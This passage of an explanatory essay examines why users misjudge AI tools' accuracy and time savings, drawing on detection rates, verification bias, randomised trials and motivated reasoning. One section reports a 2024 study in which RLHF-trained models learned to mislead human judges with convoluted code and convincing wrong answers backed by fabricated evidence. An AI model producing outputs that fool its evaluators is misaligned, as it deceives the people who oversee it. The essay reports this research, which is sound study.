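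| Share of errors noticed | Success seen with the 95% tool | Success seen with the 80% tool | Chance of no noticed error in 20 tasks, 95% tool | Same chance, 80% tool | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 80% | 36% | 1.2% | 31 |
| 30% | 98.5% | 94% | 74% | 29% | 2.5 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

If the user notices 30% of errors, the same 20 apparent successes raise their confidence from 50% to only 72%. They would need about 74 tasks without a noticed error to get as much evidence as from 20 fully checked successes. If the user can't detect any errors, no number of tasks would help, and treating the clean record as evidence would be bootstrapping, as it is in Roxanne's case.

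If the user is equally good at spotting both tools' errors, *d* cancels out of the ratio, so each noticed error is as informative as before and still favours the worse tool by 4 to 1. But the same overall record can favour either tool, depending on what share of errors the user notices. For example, a user might notice exactly one error in 20 tasks. If they notice every error, this record favours the 95% tool by about 6.5 to 1. If they notice only 30% of errors, it favours the 80% tool by about 1.6 to 1.

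The formula also shows why two honest people can disagree about the same tool. If a tool is 80% accurate, an expert who catches 90% of its errors sees it succeed 82% of the time, while a beginner who catches 30% sees it succeed 94% of the time. The expert may seem more sceptical only because they notice more errors. Someone who hears a reported success rate cannot work out the tool's accuracy without knowing the user's detection rate. A report of 94% success means that the tool is 90% accurate if the user notices 60% of errors, 80% accurate if they notice 30%, and only 40% accurate if they notice 10%. Missed errors also weaken the rule of three. If a user notices 30% of failures, thirty tasks without a noticed failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about a third, rather than a tenth.

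This is a simplified picture. Users sometimes reject correct answers, which can make the tool look worse than it is. Some errors are also easier to see or more serious than others, and a user who misses only trivial ones has little to worry about.

### What determines the detection rate?

How much users can learn from the results depends most obviously on their expertise. Magnus could see that ChatGPT was wrong about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis because he already knew something about the thesis. But people often use AI tools for things they don't know, so they may be most impressed by the results they are least able to judge. Varda, for example, found AI most useful for navigating unfamiliar code, where he was presumably less likely to notice a mistake than in code he had written himself.

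Users also learn more from output they can run or look up. If a program crashes, the user knows it has an error, and a reader can search for a cited court case to see whether it exists. An employer can't test a recommendation about which job applicant to interview this way, since they may never find out how the others would have done. Even programs can be hard to check, because running one shows only that it works on the inputs the user tried. Someone who logged in normally would not have noticed the missing check in Cloudflare's OAuth library.

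That flaw was also an omission, which is hard to notice when everything the answer does say is correct. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of two models OpenAI released that November, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one question-answering test because it was more likely to omit key facts. A user who read only the answers could easily have missed the decline.

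Some errors appear only later. A chatbot's mistake in a tax return may surface at an audit two years after the user recommended the chatbot to friends. Users will have found a smaller share of the errors after a week than after two years, so early reports about a new tool are likely to be too favourable even if nobody is careless.

Finally, checking takes effort. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, says that people usually know when something they are making is finished, but "when to stop verification is less obvious" because they don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. Users can catch more errors by checking for longer, but this uses up some of the time the tool saved.

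In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that the format of a chatbot's answer discourages this effort. A search engine returns several documents for the reader to compare, while a chatbot combines searching, selecting and explaining in one fluent reply. They warn that such systems succeed "by making evaluation optional". They base this argument on the design of the systems and do not measure how much people check.

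### Why experience doesn't always correct mistakes

People who overrate a tool may never find out, because the outcomes they see can sustain unfounded confidence. The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth gave this explanation in their 1978 paper *Confidence in Judgment*, which asked why people remain confident in judgments that research has shown to be poor.

For example, a hiring manager sees only how the accepted applicants perform. If 80% of all the applicants would have done well, a manager who chose by tossing a coin would see about 80% of the new staff do well. The manager might take this as proof of good judgment, without seeing that the rejected applicants would have done equally well. The company also trains the people it hires, so some succeed because of training that the rejected applicants didn't get.

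People choose tasks for AI tools in a similar way. A user gives a tool the tasks they expect it to do well, sees mostly good results, and concludes that they know what the tool is good for. To test this, they would also have to give it some tasks they expected it to fail. And just as the company trains its new staff, a user who believes in a draft may work on it until it is good, and then remember that the tool produced a good report. Unfounded distrust can persist in the same way, because someone who never gives the tool a difficult job never sees it succeed at one.

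Hogarth later distinguished kind learning environments from wicked ones. In a kind environment, feedback is prompt and accurate, so people's intuitions improve with practice. A tennis player, for example, sees where every ball lands. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing or misleading, and practice can make people more confident without making them better. One of Hogarth's examples, taken from the physician Lewis Thomas, is an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He diagnosed patients by feeling their tongues, and his predictions came true because he spread the disease by not washing his hands between patients.

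Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein used this distinction in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman was known for studying the errors of intuitive judgment, and Klein for studying firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often excellent. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on when an intuition deserves trust. The environment must contain stable patterns, and people must have had enough practice and good feedback to learn them. They also agreed that an expert's feeling of confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

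A programmer who thoroughly tests everything a model writes may meet both conditions, at least for errors the tests can catch. After some months, this programmer's sense that "it usually gets this sort of thing wrong" is probably worth taking seriously. Someone who uses a chatbot for health advice and seldom finds out whether the advice was correct gets practice without feedback. One person can be in both positions with the same tool. Kahneman and Klein noted that professionals can have real expertise in some of their tasks and none in others, without noticing where the boundary is.

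### Checking only what looks suspicious

Many users check an answer only when it looks odd, which can lead them to overestimate how good they are at noticing errors. Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. It arises when they evaluate a test using only patients who also had a second, more accurate test, and doctors mostly ordered the second test because the first was positive.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A scan flags 60 of them, or 60% of cases, along with 90 healthy patients. Doctors then biopsy all 150 flagged patients but only one in ten of the other 850. Those 85 extra biopsies find about 4 of the 40 cases the scan missed. A researcher who looks only at patients with biopsies will count 64 cases, 60 of them flagged by the scan, and conclude that the scan finds 94% of cases.

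For someone using an AI tool, suspicion takes the place of the scan. Suppose again that 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and that the user finds 6 of these suspicious. They look up those 6, along with one in ten of the answers that seemed fine, and find one or two more errors. Since they suspected six of the seven or eight errors they now know of, they conclude that they spot about 80% of the tool's mistakes, when they actually spot 30%. If they never look up an answer that seems fine, they will have suspected every error they know of, and will seem to catch them all.

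In 1983 the biostatistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes showed how to correct for this in medicine. If doctors choose the extra patients at random, each missed case in that one-in-ten sample counts as ten, so the 4 cases become 40 and the calculation gives the scan's true rate of 60%. A user can therefore learn more about their detection rate from a few checks on randomly chosen answers that look fine than from many checks on suspicious ones. They can also measure it by planting known errors.

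### Training can make errors harder to see

The detection rate depends on the tool as well as the user. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method, could lower it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, the training may favour such answers.

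The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and the students could run the programs and write their own tests. The judges didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training, and they earned more for correct decisions.

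After the training, the judges approved more outputs, but the outputs were barely more accurate. When models learned from a large public collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, the share of wrong answers that judges caught fell from about 53% to about 30%, the same detection rate as in the example above. With a reward designed for the question-answering task, the share fell from 59% to 35%. For programs, it fell from 70% to 52%. To make the comparison fair, the researchers calculated these rates on questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

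The students made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, even though they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests. The programs had become more convoluted, so the students had to rely on simple tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. Wrong answers about the passages had become more consistent and came with more convincing evidence, some of it fabricated.

The programming result is partly a product of the set-up, because Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate what hurried students check. The result with public preference data is more worrying, because developers did use such data. Three minutes is also very little time to check an answer about a passage of several thousand words, and a patient reader would have caught more. When the researchers instead rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose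 and the models misled people much less often. Developers can use this kind of reward wherever a program can mark the output.

The models in the experiment were small and are now old, so its percentages are a poor guide to the detection rate for a current one. The possibility it demonstrated still matters for the argument from use. For example, a tool might improve from 80% to 90% accuracy while the user's detection rate falls from 60% to 15% because the remaining errors are subtler. The user would see success rise from 88% to 98.5% and think the errors had almost disappeared, even though the share of outputs with unnoticed errors had risen slightly, from 8% to 8.5%.

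People who publish the work of much stronger systems can also miss its errors. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company revised fourteen of the manuscripts and withdrew three others the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. Errors in published mathematics are fairly easy to find, because anyone with the training can examine the argument. This one was found within a day, but a wrong sign in a private spreadsheet might go unnoticed for years.

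### When models guess

A tool's failure is easy to notice when it responds "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) gives models difficult factual questions. It takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, but it is easier to understand as a guessing rate.

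The rate varied widely among leading models in autumn 2026. In late October it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis measured 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

The guessing rate covers only the questions that a model did not get right, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so with an 11% guessing rate it got about 5% wrong and declined about 37%. The firm also publishes a score that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 48, together with its guessing rate, implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong, and declined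 17%. About one in five of Claude's answers was wrong, compared with about one in thirteen of Gemini's. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, so error rates in everyday use are probably lower.

A user who couldn't recognise any of the wrong answers would notice only the refusals. For every 100 questions, they would see Claude fail 17 times and Gemini 37 times. Claude would look much more reliable, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Claude also gave about seven more right answers, so someone who can easily check the answers might reasonably prefer it. But a user who can't recognise the wrong answers would be choosing without knowing that Claude gave more of them.

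These rates can change quickly between versions, so a user's sense of when to believe a tool can go out of date. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Someone who had learned from GPT-5.6 Sol that a confident answer means little would have been too suspicious of GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis had revised the questions in between, but that probably doesn't explain the rise, since GPT-6 Astra's rate was almost the same on both sets.

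### Whose tasks?

Even a user who notices every error learns mainly about their own tasks. In 2015 Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer redefined a kind environment as one where the situation in which people learn matches the one in which they apply what they learned. Perfect feedback can still mislead someone who moves on to a different task, or who takes advice from a person with different tasks.

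OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's own researchers use coding agents, shows how much success rates can differ between tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between 1 August and 18 October 2026 the agents succeeded without human help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving finished models. A task on which an agent needed one hint from a person would not count as a success, so the agents could still be useful even where the rate was low.

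Two researchers at the company could use the same agents, disagree about whether the agents are reliable, and both be right about their own work. If one gives the agents four monitoring tasks for every serving task and the other does the reverse, then at these rates the first would see about 68% of tasks succeed and the second about 36%.

A change in the tasks people delegate can also look like an improvement in the tool. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, but it cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. The Rundown AI notes that stronger models and better choices about delegation could both explain the rise. The same is true of one person's experience. A researcher who starts by dividing delegated work equally between monitoring and serving code would see 52%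 success. If they learned to make nine in ten of their requests about monitoring, they would see 74%, with no change in the agents. They would have become better at using the tool, which is useful, but they would be wrong to conclude that the agents had improved.

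## Do users' impressions match what is measured?

Uplift is harder to judge than the quality of an AI tool's output, because users can inspect the output but can't observe how the work would have gone without the tool. Suppose a person writes a report in 50 minutes with a chatbot's help. They can time that, but they have to guess how long the same report would have taken without the chatbot. If they guess an hour, they will say they saved ten minutes, but if the true figure was 48 minutes, they lost two. They can't settle the matter by writing the report again, because the second attempt would benefit from the first. A bad guess matters less when the gain is as large as the one Varda reported for the OAuth library.

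Researchers can measure an AI tool's uplift with a randomised trial instead of guessing it. If they also ask users how much time the tool saved, they can calculate the perception gap, which is the difference between the uplift users report and the uplift measured for the same work.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do, ran a trial of this kind in the first half of 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and the project had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to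 add, and predicted how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that job. Of the 246 jobs they completed, 136 allowed AI and 110 did not. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the jobs took 19% longer when they could use AI. Their impression was off by 39 percentage points, and they were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time. Outside experts' predictions were less accurate than the developers' own, with a group of 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

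These developers predicted fairly well which jobs would take longer (the correlation with the actual times was about 0.6, with or without AI). They also reported how long they spent on each job, and the results are based on those reports. Although they could time a single job reasonably well, they could not detect the average difference between two sets of jobs.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from 2% to 39% longer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reproduced this interval from METR's public data, then applied a stricter method for small groups and got a range that just included zero. The evidence for the perception gap is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown, because developers who believed in a 20% saving would have been badly mistaken even if AI had made no difference.

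The trial covered only 16 people, who worked on mature, high-standard projects they knew very well. Fewer than half had used Cursor before, and programmers who depend on AI may have been less willing to take part. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising, and thought their results were consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. Varda had noticed a similar pattern in his own work. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in the trial, so the 19% figure does not show how AI affects programmers today. In METR's follow-up trial in late 2025, returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, though METR warned of selection problems. The first trial is still useful as evidence of how well people judge their own speed.

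### Why the developers may not have noticed

The researchers examined screen recordings of 74 of the jobs. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, reviewing them and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. A developer might remember the moment a page of code appeared and forget the minutes spent getting it and rejecting it, but the trial did not test this explanation.

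Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor after the trial. When asked how long the work took, they may have reported how easy it felt. Someone may prefer an easier hour to a harder fifty minutes, but calling the easier hour a time saving would be inaccurate.

It is also possible that AI did help on most of the jobs. Nobody did the same job both with and without AI, so the trial can give an average effect but not the share of jobs on which AI saved time. Lijo calculated that this share could be anywhere from 3% to 82%. Suppose that AI saves ten minutes on each of eight jobs and wastes an hour on each of the other two. It has helped on 80% of the jobs, but the developer has lost 40 minutes overall. A developer who counts the eight successes could honestly report that AI usually saves time. Glyph's slot machine has the opposite pattern, with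 rare, large wins and frequent, small losses, but counting wins would mislead the user just as badly in both cases.

Over-optimism may also have caused some of the slowdown. Becker and colleagues list it among the five factors that probably contributed. The developers were always free to ignore the AI, so anyone who had known it would delay a particular repair could have done that repair by hand.

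### Small tasks with a chatbot

The developers were doing skilled work in which AI could plausibly have saved hours. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked at much smaller tasks in three studies with a total of 2,691 American adults, recruited online. They preregistered the studies, publishing their plans before collecting the data. Each of the 12 kinds of task had an easy and a harder version. For example, participants added 27 and 56 or a column of seven numbers, and named one Olympic medallist or five.

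In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each and could ask a chatbot for help. They used it on 47% of the tasks, while people in a separate group who only read the tasks said they would use it on 33%. On the easy versions, the figures were 38% and 20%. If people also underestimate their past use, which the study did not test, they will struggle to work out their success rate with a tool because they won't know how many times they have tried it.

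In the second study, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take, and 1,001 others did them, either alone or with a chatbot they had to consult at least once. The first group predicted that AI would save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved the second group 7.5 seconds, which was too little to distinguish from zero. On the easy versions, people took 70 seconds with the chatbot and 60 without it. If easy and harder versions were equally common, AI must have saved roughly 25 seconds on the harder ones, so the results don't show that it was useless for tasks this small.

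The error came from people's predictions of how long they would take with AI. They expected to need 43 seconds, but the true figure was 86. Their predictions for working alone were close, at 99 seconds against an actual 94. They seem to have overlooked the work of using the tool. Writing the prompt took an average of 49 seconds, longer than dealing with the reply, and 41% of the prompts were copied from the instructions. People expected help from a highly intelligent person to save only about 11 seconds, so they did not assume that all help would be as fast as they expected AI to be.

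The chatbot did make the tasks easier. People who had it rated their effort at an average of 1.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.4 for people who worked alone. Participants had correctly expected a difference but overestimated its size. This fits the idea that METR's developers partly mistook ease for speed.

### From use to belief and back to use

In their third study, Yu and colleagues tested whether people correct such a mistake once they have tried the tool. They randomly assigned 592 people to begin with two tasks using AI, two tasks alone, or no tasks. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. People who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started alone. Starting alone made no detectable difference compared with starting with no tasks, so the two tasks with AI must have raised later use.

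The researchers then asked participants how much they agreed that doing the tasks alone was faster. Most agreed, and they were right on average, since those who chose AI took about seven seconds longer. But people who had started with two chatbot tasks agreed less, so using the chatbot had weakened a correct belief.

This is direct evidence of a loop in which using a tool makes people think better of its speed and then use it more. The results can't be explained by people who like a tool choosing to keep using it, as enthusiasm among regular users in a survey could be, because participants were randomly assigned to start with or without AI. AI wasn't actually faster, and the people who started with it had seen two tasks done with AI and had nothing to compare them with. That experience could make the chatbot familiar, but they couldn't judge from it whether AI saved time. Someone who sincerely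 cites a belief formed this way as the lesson of experience is still making the mistake that Bjarnason complained of.

The evidence is weakest for the step in the loop where beliefs about speed affect people's later choices. The researchers asked about speed after people had made these choices, so some participants may have kept using AI out of habit and then justified it by saying it was faster. When asked for their reasons, both those who used AI and those who worked alone often said their choice was quicker. This suggests that beliefs about speed do affect the choice, but people's explanations of their own behaviour are not very strong evidence.

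The studies also have limits. They used GPT-4o, an old model, in a chat box on a survey page. All the tasks took less than five minutes, and participants had little reason to care about the results. The effect on later use lasted at least two tasks, but nobody tracked it beyond one session. For most tasks, one group made the predictions and another did the work, so the 48-second gap compares one group's expectations with another group's results. Unlike METR's trial, it does not show how wrong individuals were about work they had just done. A newer model would probably do better on the harder tasks, but it would make less difference to adding 27 and 56, because typing the question takes longer than most people need to do the sum.

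### Overrating a score without overrating the tool

People can misjudge how well they did with AI as well as how fast they were. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to ask GPT-4o at least one thing about every question. They got 13.0 questions right on average, compared with 9.5 for a large group without AI in an earlier study, but they thought they had got 16.5 right. Their average confidence was 77 out of 100 for wrong answers and 82 for right ones, so it would have been little help in deciding which answers to check.

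In *AI makes us overestimate our knowledge and performance*, an essay for the Boston radio station WBUR, Joelle Renstrom took this as evidence that AI makes people worse at assessing themselves. The paper's second experiment makes this doubtful. The researchers recruited new groups with and without AI and offered a bonus for accurate guesses of their own scores. People with AI scored 13.3 and guessed 17.1, while those without it scored 9.7 and guessed 13.6. Both groups overrated themselves by almost four questions, so most people would probably have been overconfident on this test with or without AI.

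Both groups greatly overestimated their scores, but by about the same amount, so the errors cancelled out when the groups were compared. Their average guesses differed by 3.5 questions and their scores by 3.6. A single user can't rely on this, because they have to guess both figures themselves. In the first experiment, people with AI thought they would have got 11.6 questions right without it, which implies an uplift of 4.9. They were right that AI had helped, but the uplift compared with the earlier group was only about 3.5.

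People do not always overrate their performance, either. In a 704-person experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants slightly underestimated how many questions they would answer correctly in a final test. The average error was 0.9 of a question in the group that had worked without AI and 0.5 in the group that had simply used AI. The differences between the experiment's groups were not significant.

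### Programmers who guessed too low

In one early trial, users underestimated how much an AI tool helped them. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They randomly chose who could use GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Among those who finished, the programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes the others took. Copilot's users estimated, on average, that it had increased their productivity by 35%.

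The true gap was larger than the difference between these two percentages. Someone who finishes in 71 minutes instead of 161 works about 2.3 times as fast, a productivity increase of more than 120%. A 35% increase would have cut the time by only about a quarter. Surveys often mix up time saved and productivity gained, and the difference between the two percentages grows as the gain gets larger.

The researchers also showed a one-minute video about Copilot to the programmers who had worked without it, then asked them the same question. Their average guess was also 35%. An hour or so of using the tool had made no difference to the average estimate, which suggests that the users were reporting a general impression of such tools rather than anything they had observed. The users had still learned something, because the highest monthly price at which they were interested in Copilot averaged $27,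 compared with $17 in the other group.

Most of this trial's authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot, and the task was a small, standard exercise with automatic tests. The confidence interval for the saving was very wide, from 21% to 89%. Despite these limits, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always exaggerate how much AI helps them. If people start from a fixed impression that AI saves about a quarter or a third of their time, they will overstate small savings and understate large ones. METR's developers, who predicted a saving of 24%, would fit this pattern too, though two trials are not enough to establish it.

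### Speed, errors and value

An accurate measurement of time can still mislead if some of the work has been shifted to someone else. Lijo imagines two analysts using AI to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the AI's draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it off after six minutes. The second analyst's measured time is shorter, but somebody else is left to find the two errors.

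Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found something similar when they gave management consultants a task they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved about 11.5 minutes per task but gave roughly one extra wrong answer in every four tasks. By Lijo's calculation, the saving was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right (11.5 ÷ 0.245). A consultant could have correctly reported that the tool made them faster, but that speed would have been a poor reason to use it for this task.

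A real gain in speed can also add less value than it suggests. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, how much AI was helping them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

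People can accurately report a large speedup from AI even when it adds little value. Suppose someone works a 40-hour week and spends four of those hours using AI to build a small website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. With the other 36 hours of ordinary work, they have done 156 hours' worth of work in 40, so they can report being 3.9 times as fast. But they would never have spent 120 hours on the website without AI, and if the site is only slightly useful, the week was hardly more valuable than usual. The developers in METR's trial could not raise their measured speed this way, because they listed their jobs before being randomly assigned which ones they could use AI for. Surveys and trials may therefore disagree partly because they measure different things. The difference between a report and a measurement is a perception gap only if both concern the same work.

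The answers about value are still impressions. METR examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They knew about the earlier trial, so they may have corrected for the usual exaggeration, or overcorrected. They may also do work that AI helps with less. METR weakly favours the first explanation, but nobody measured whether its staff were more accurate than the other respondents.

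The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for one month. That suggests they meant what they said about the benefits, but it doesn't show that they were right, since someone who wrongly believes a tool doubles their output would also offer a lot for it. METR considers this evidence weak because nobody had to pay, an AI model estimated the salaries, and some people offered more than their entire estimated pay.

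Users can be satisfied with a tool and still report that it saves them little time. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers, 86% were satisfied with Copilot, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour. Managers may also disagree with their staff about a tool's effects. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) cites a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in which about 90% of executives believed that AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. The executives' view is also an impression, and both groups could be right if employees finish some tasks sooner but their companies don't produce more as a result.

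### Can a reader correct for the gap?

Reviews of research on AI coding tools have found that self-reports tend to be more favourable than measurements. *Vibe Coding* (2026) places reports from users and vendors at the top of the range of results and independent measurements at the bottom, about 70 percentage points apart at the extremes. It compares the 50% gain reported by Anthropic's staff in the company's own study with the slowdown METR measured. The two studies involved different people doing different work, so the review goes too far when it attributes the whole difference to the method of measurement on the grounds that the models were similar. Some of Anthropic's engineers may really have been faster.

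*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a November 2026 review, also found that neutral and negative results were more common among objective measurements than among users' impressions. It points out that survey wording can contribute to this difference. If a survey asks people whether they agree that AI makes them more productive, those it slows down and those it doesn't affect will both disagree, so their answers don't distinguish a loss of productivity from no change.

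Activity logs can show whether people's behaviour changed, but they don't always measure uplift. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82% of the developers surveyed said that AI had made them more productive, and logs showed that the amount AI users typed was growing by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users. These results are consistent, but people can write more code without finishing sooner. When developers in METR's study could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the expected length of the job, and still took longer.

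The best of this evidence suggests that AI tools can help. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 engineers at Microsoft for 43 weeks. They estimated that engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in weeks when they didn't use it. This estimate doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how much time they saved. The study compared different weeks for the same engineer, so differences in talent can't explain the result, and it allowed for how much effort people put in each week. But the engineers chose when to use Copilot, and they may have chosen weeks when the work suited it. Microsoft also has an interest in the answer.

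Users can therefore be wrong about how much a tool helps, and even about whether it helps or hinders, though the real gains may still be large. No standard correction can be applied to their estimates. Subtracting METR's 39 points from every reported gain would have turned the freelancers' 35% into a small loss, even though Copilot had cut their time by more than half.

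## How do motives and expectations affect a user's judgement?

People can misjudge how much time an AI tool saved them even when they don't care whether it works, but many do care. A manager who persuaded a company to buy a tool would like it to work, while an illustrator whose clients are trying it may hope that it doesn't. Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for judging evidence more leniently or more harshly depending on the conclusion one wants.

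### Why bad news gets a second look

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) reviewed the evidence that motives affect reasoning. Kunda argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, but they search their memories mainly for facts and rules that support it. Because they don't notice that the search is one-sided, they keep an "illusion of objectivity". If they can't build such a case, they usually accept the unwelcome conclusion.

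In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. Women also showed no such difference when the article described only minor risks. In a later study, people with a reason to dislike a finding read the research carefully enough to recognise which parts of the method were better than others, but they still judged it unfairly and listed fewer strengths.

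Wishes also affect when people stop looking for evidence. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency, in an experiment described in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Participants put saliva on a paper strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test. In another experiment, participants read unflattering information about a student, one piece at a time, until they had made up their minds about his intelligence. Those who disliked him stopped after a few pieces, while those who liked him kept looking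 for something good.

Some of this may be rational. A healthy person has some reason to doubt a test that says they are ill, just as anyone would doubt a thermometer that read 60°C in a living room. *Wishful Thinking* (Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross, 2011) notes that psychologists have long disagreed about whether desires or earlier beliefs cause the bias. It separated the two by studying future parents who all believed that home care was better for children than day care. Those who nevertheless planned to use day care judged a study that favoured it more kindly than a rival study. *Motivated Reasoning* (2000) reports experiments that created a preference for a brand and then showed people a message about it. People examined the message more systematically when it conflicted with that preference. Desire therefore seems to affect judgement separately from earlier beliefs, even when the subject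 is only a product.

### Testing a tool one wants to like

Suppose a user who likes an AI tool gives it 20 tasks, and it gets 14 right, or 70%. The user decides that vague prompts caused four of the six failures and excludes them, which raises the success rate to 14 out of 16, or 88%. Someone who dislikes the tool could exclude six of the successes from the same results, because the tasks were easy or the training data probably contained similar answers. That would lower the rate to 8 out of 14, or 57%.

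Each of these exclusions might be defensible, but each user questioned only the results they didn't want. To judge the tool fairly, the enthusiast would also have to ask whether some successes came from lucky prompts, and the sceptic whether some failures came from unusually hard tasks.

A user can test whether the prompt was to blame for a failure by rewriting it and trying again, but retrying only the failures will raise their success rate even if the new wording is no better. Suppose a tool gets 70% of attempts right and the attempts are independent. A user who allows up to three attempts per task will get a correct answer on 97% of tasks (1 − 0.3³). This figure is useful to someone who can recognise a correct answer and who counts the time spent on every attempt, but the tool's first-try reliability is still 70%. A sceptic who gives up at the first failure has a 66% chance of giving up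 within three tasks (1 − 0.7³).

In studies that Kunda reviewed, people were less prone to some errors of judgement when they expected to defend their conclusions to others, but only if they knew they would have to before they saw the evidence. A user would therefore do better to decide what counts as a failure before running the tool. However, the people in those studies had no favourite answer, so the precaution might help less for someone who has one.

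### Justifying effort and money

In 1959 Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills invited college women to join a discussion group about sex. Some first had to pass an embarrassing test by reading obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter. Others read milder words or took no test. All then listened to the same recording of the group, which the researchers had made as dull as they could. The women who had taken the embarrassing test rated the discussion more highly than the others did. The usual explanation is that people don't like to think they suffered for nothing.

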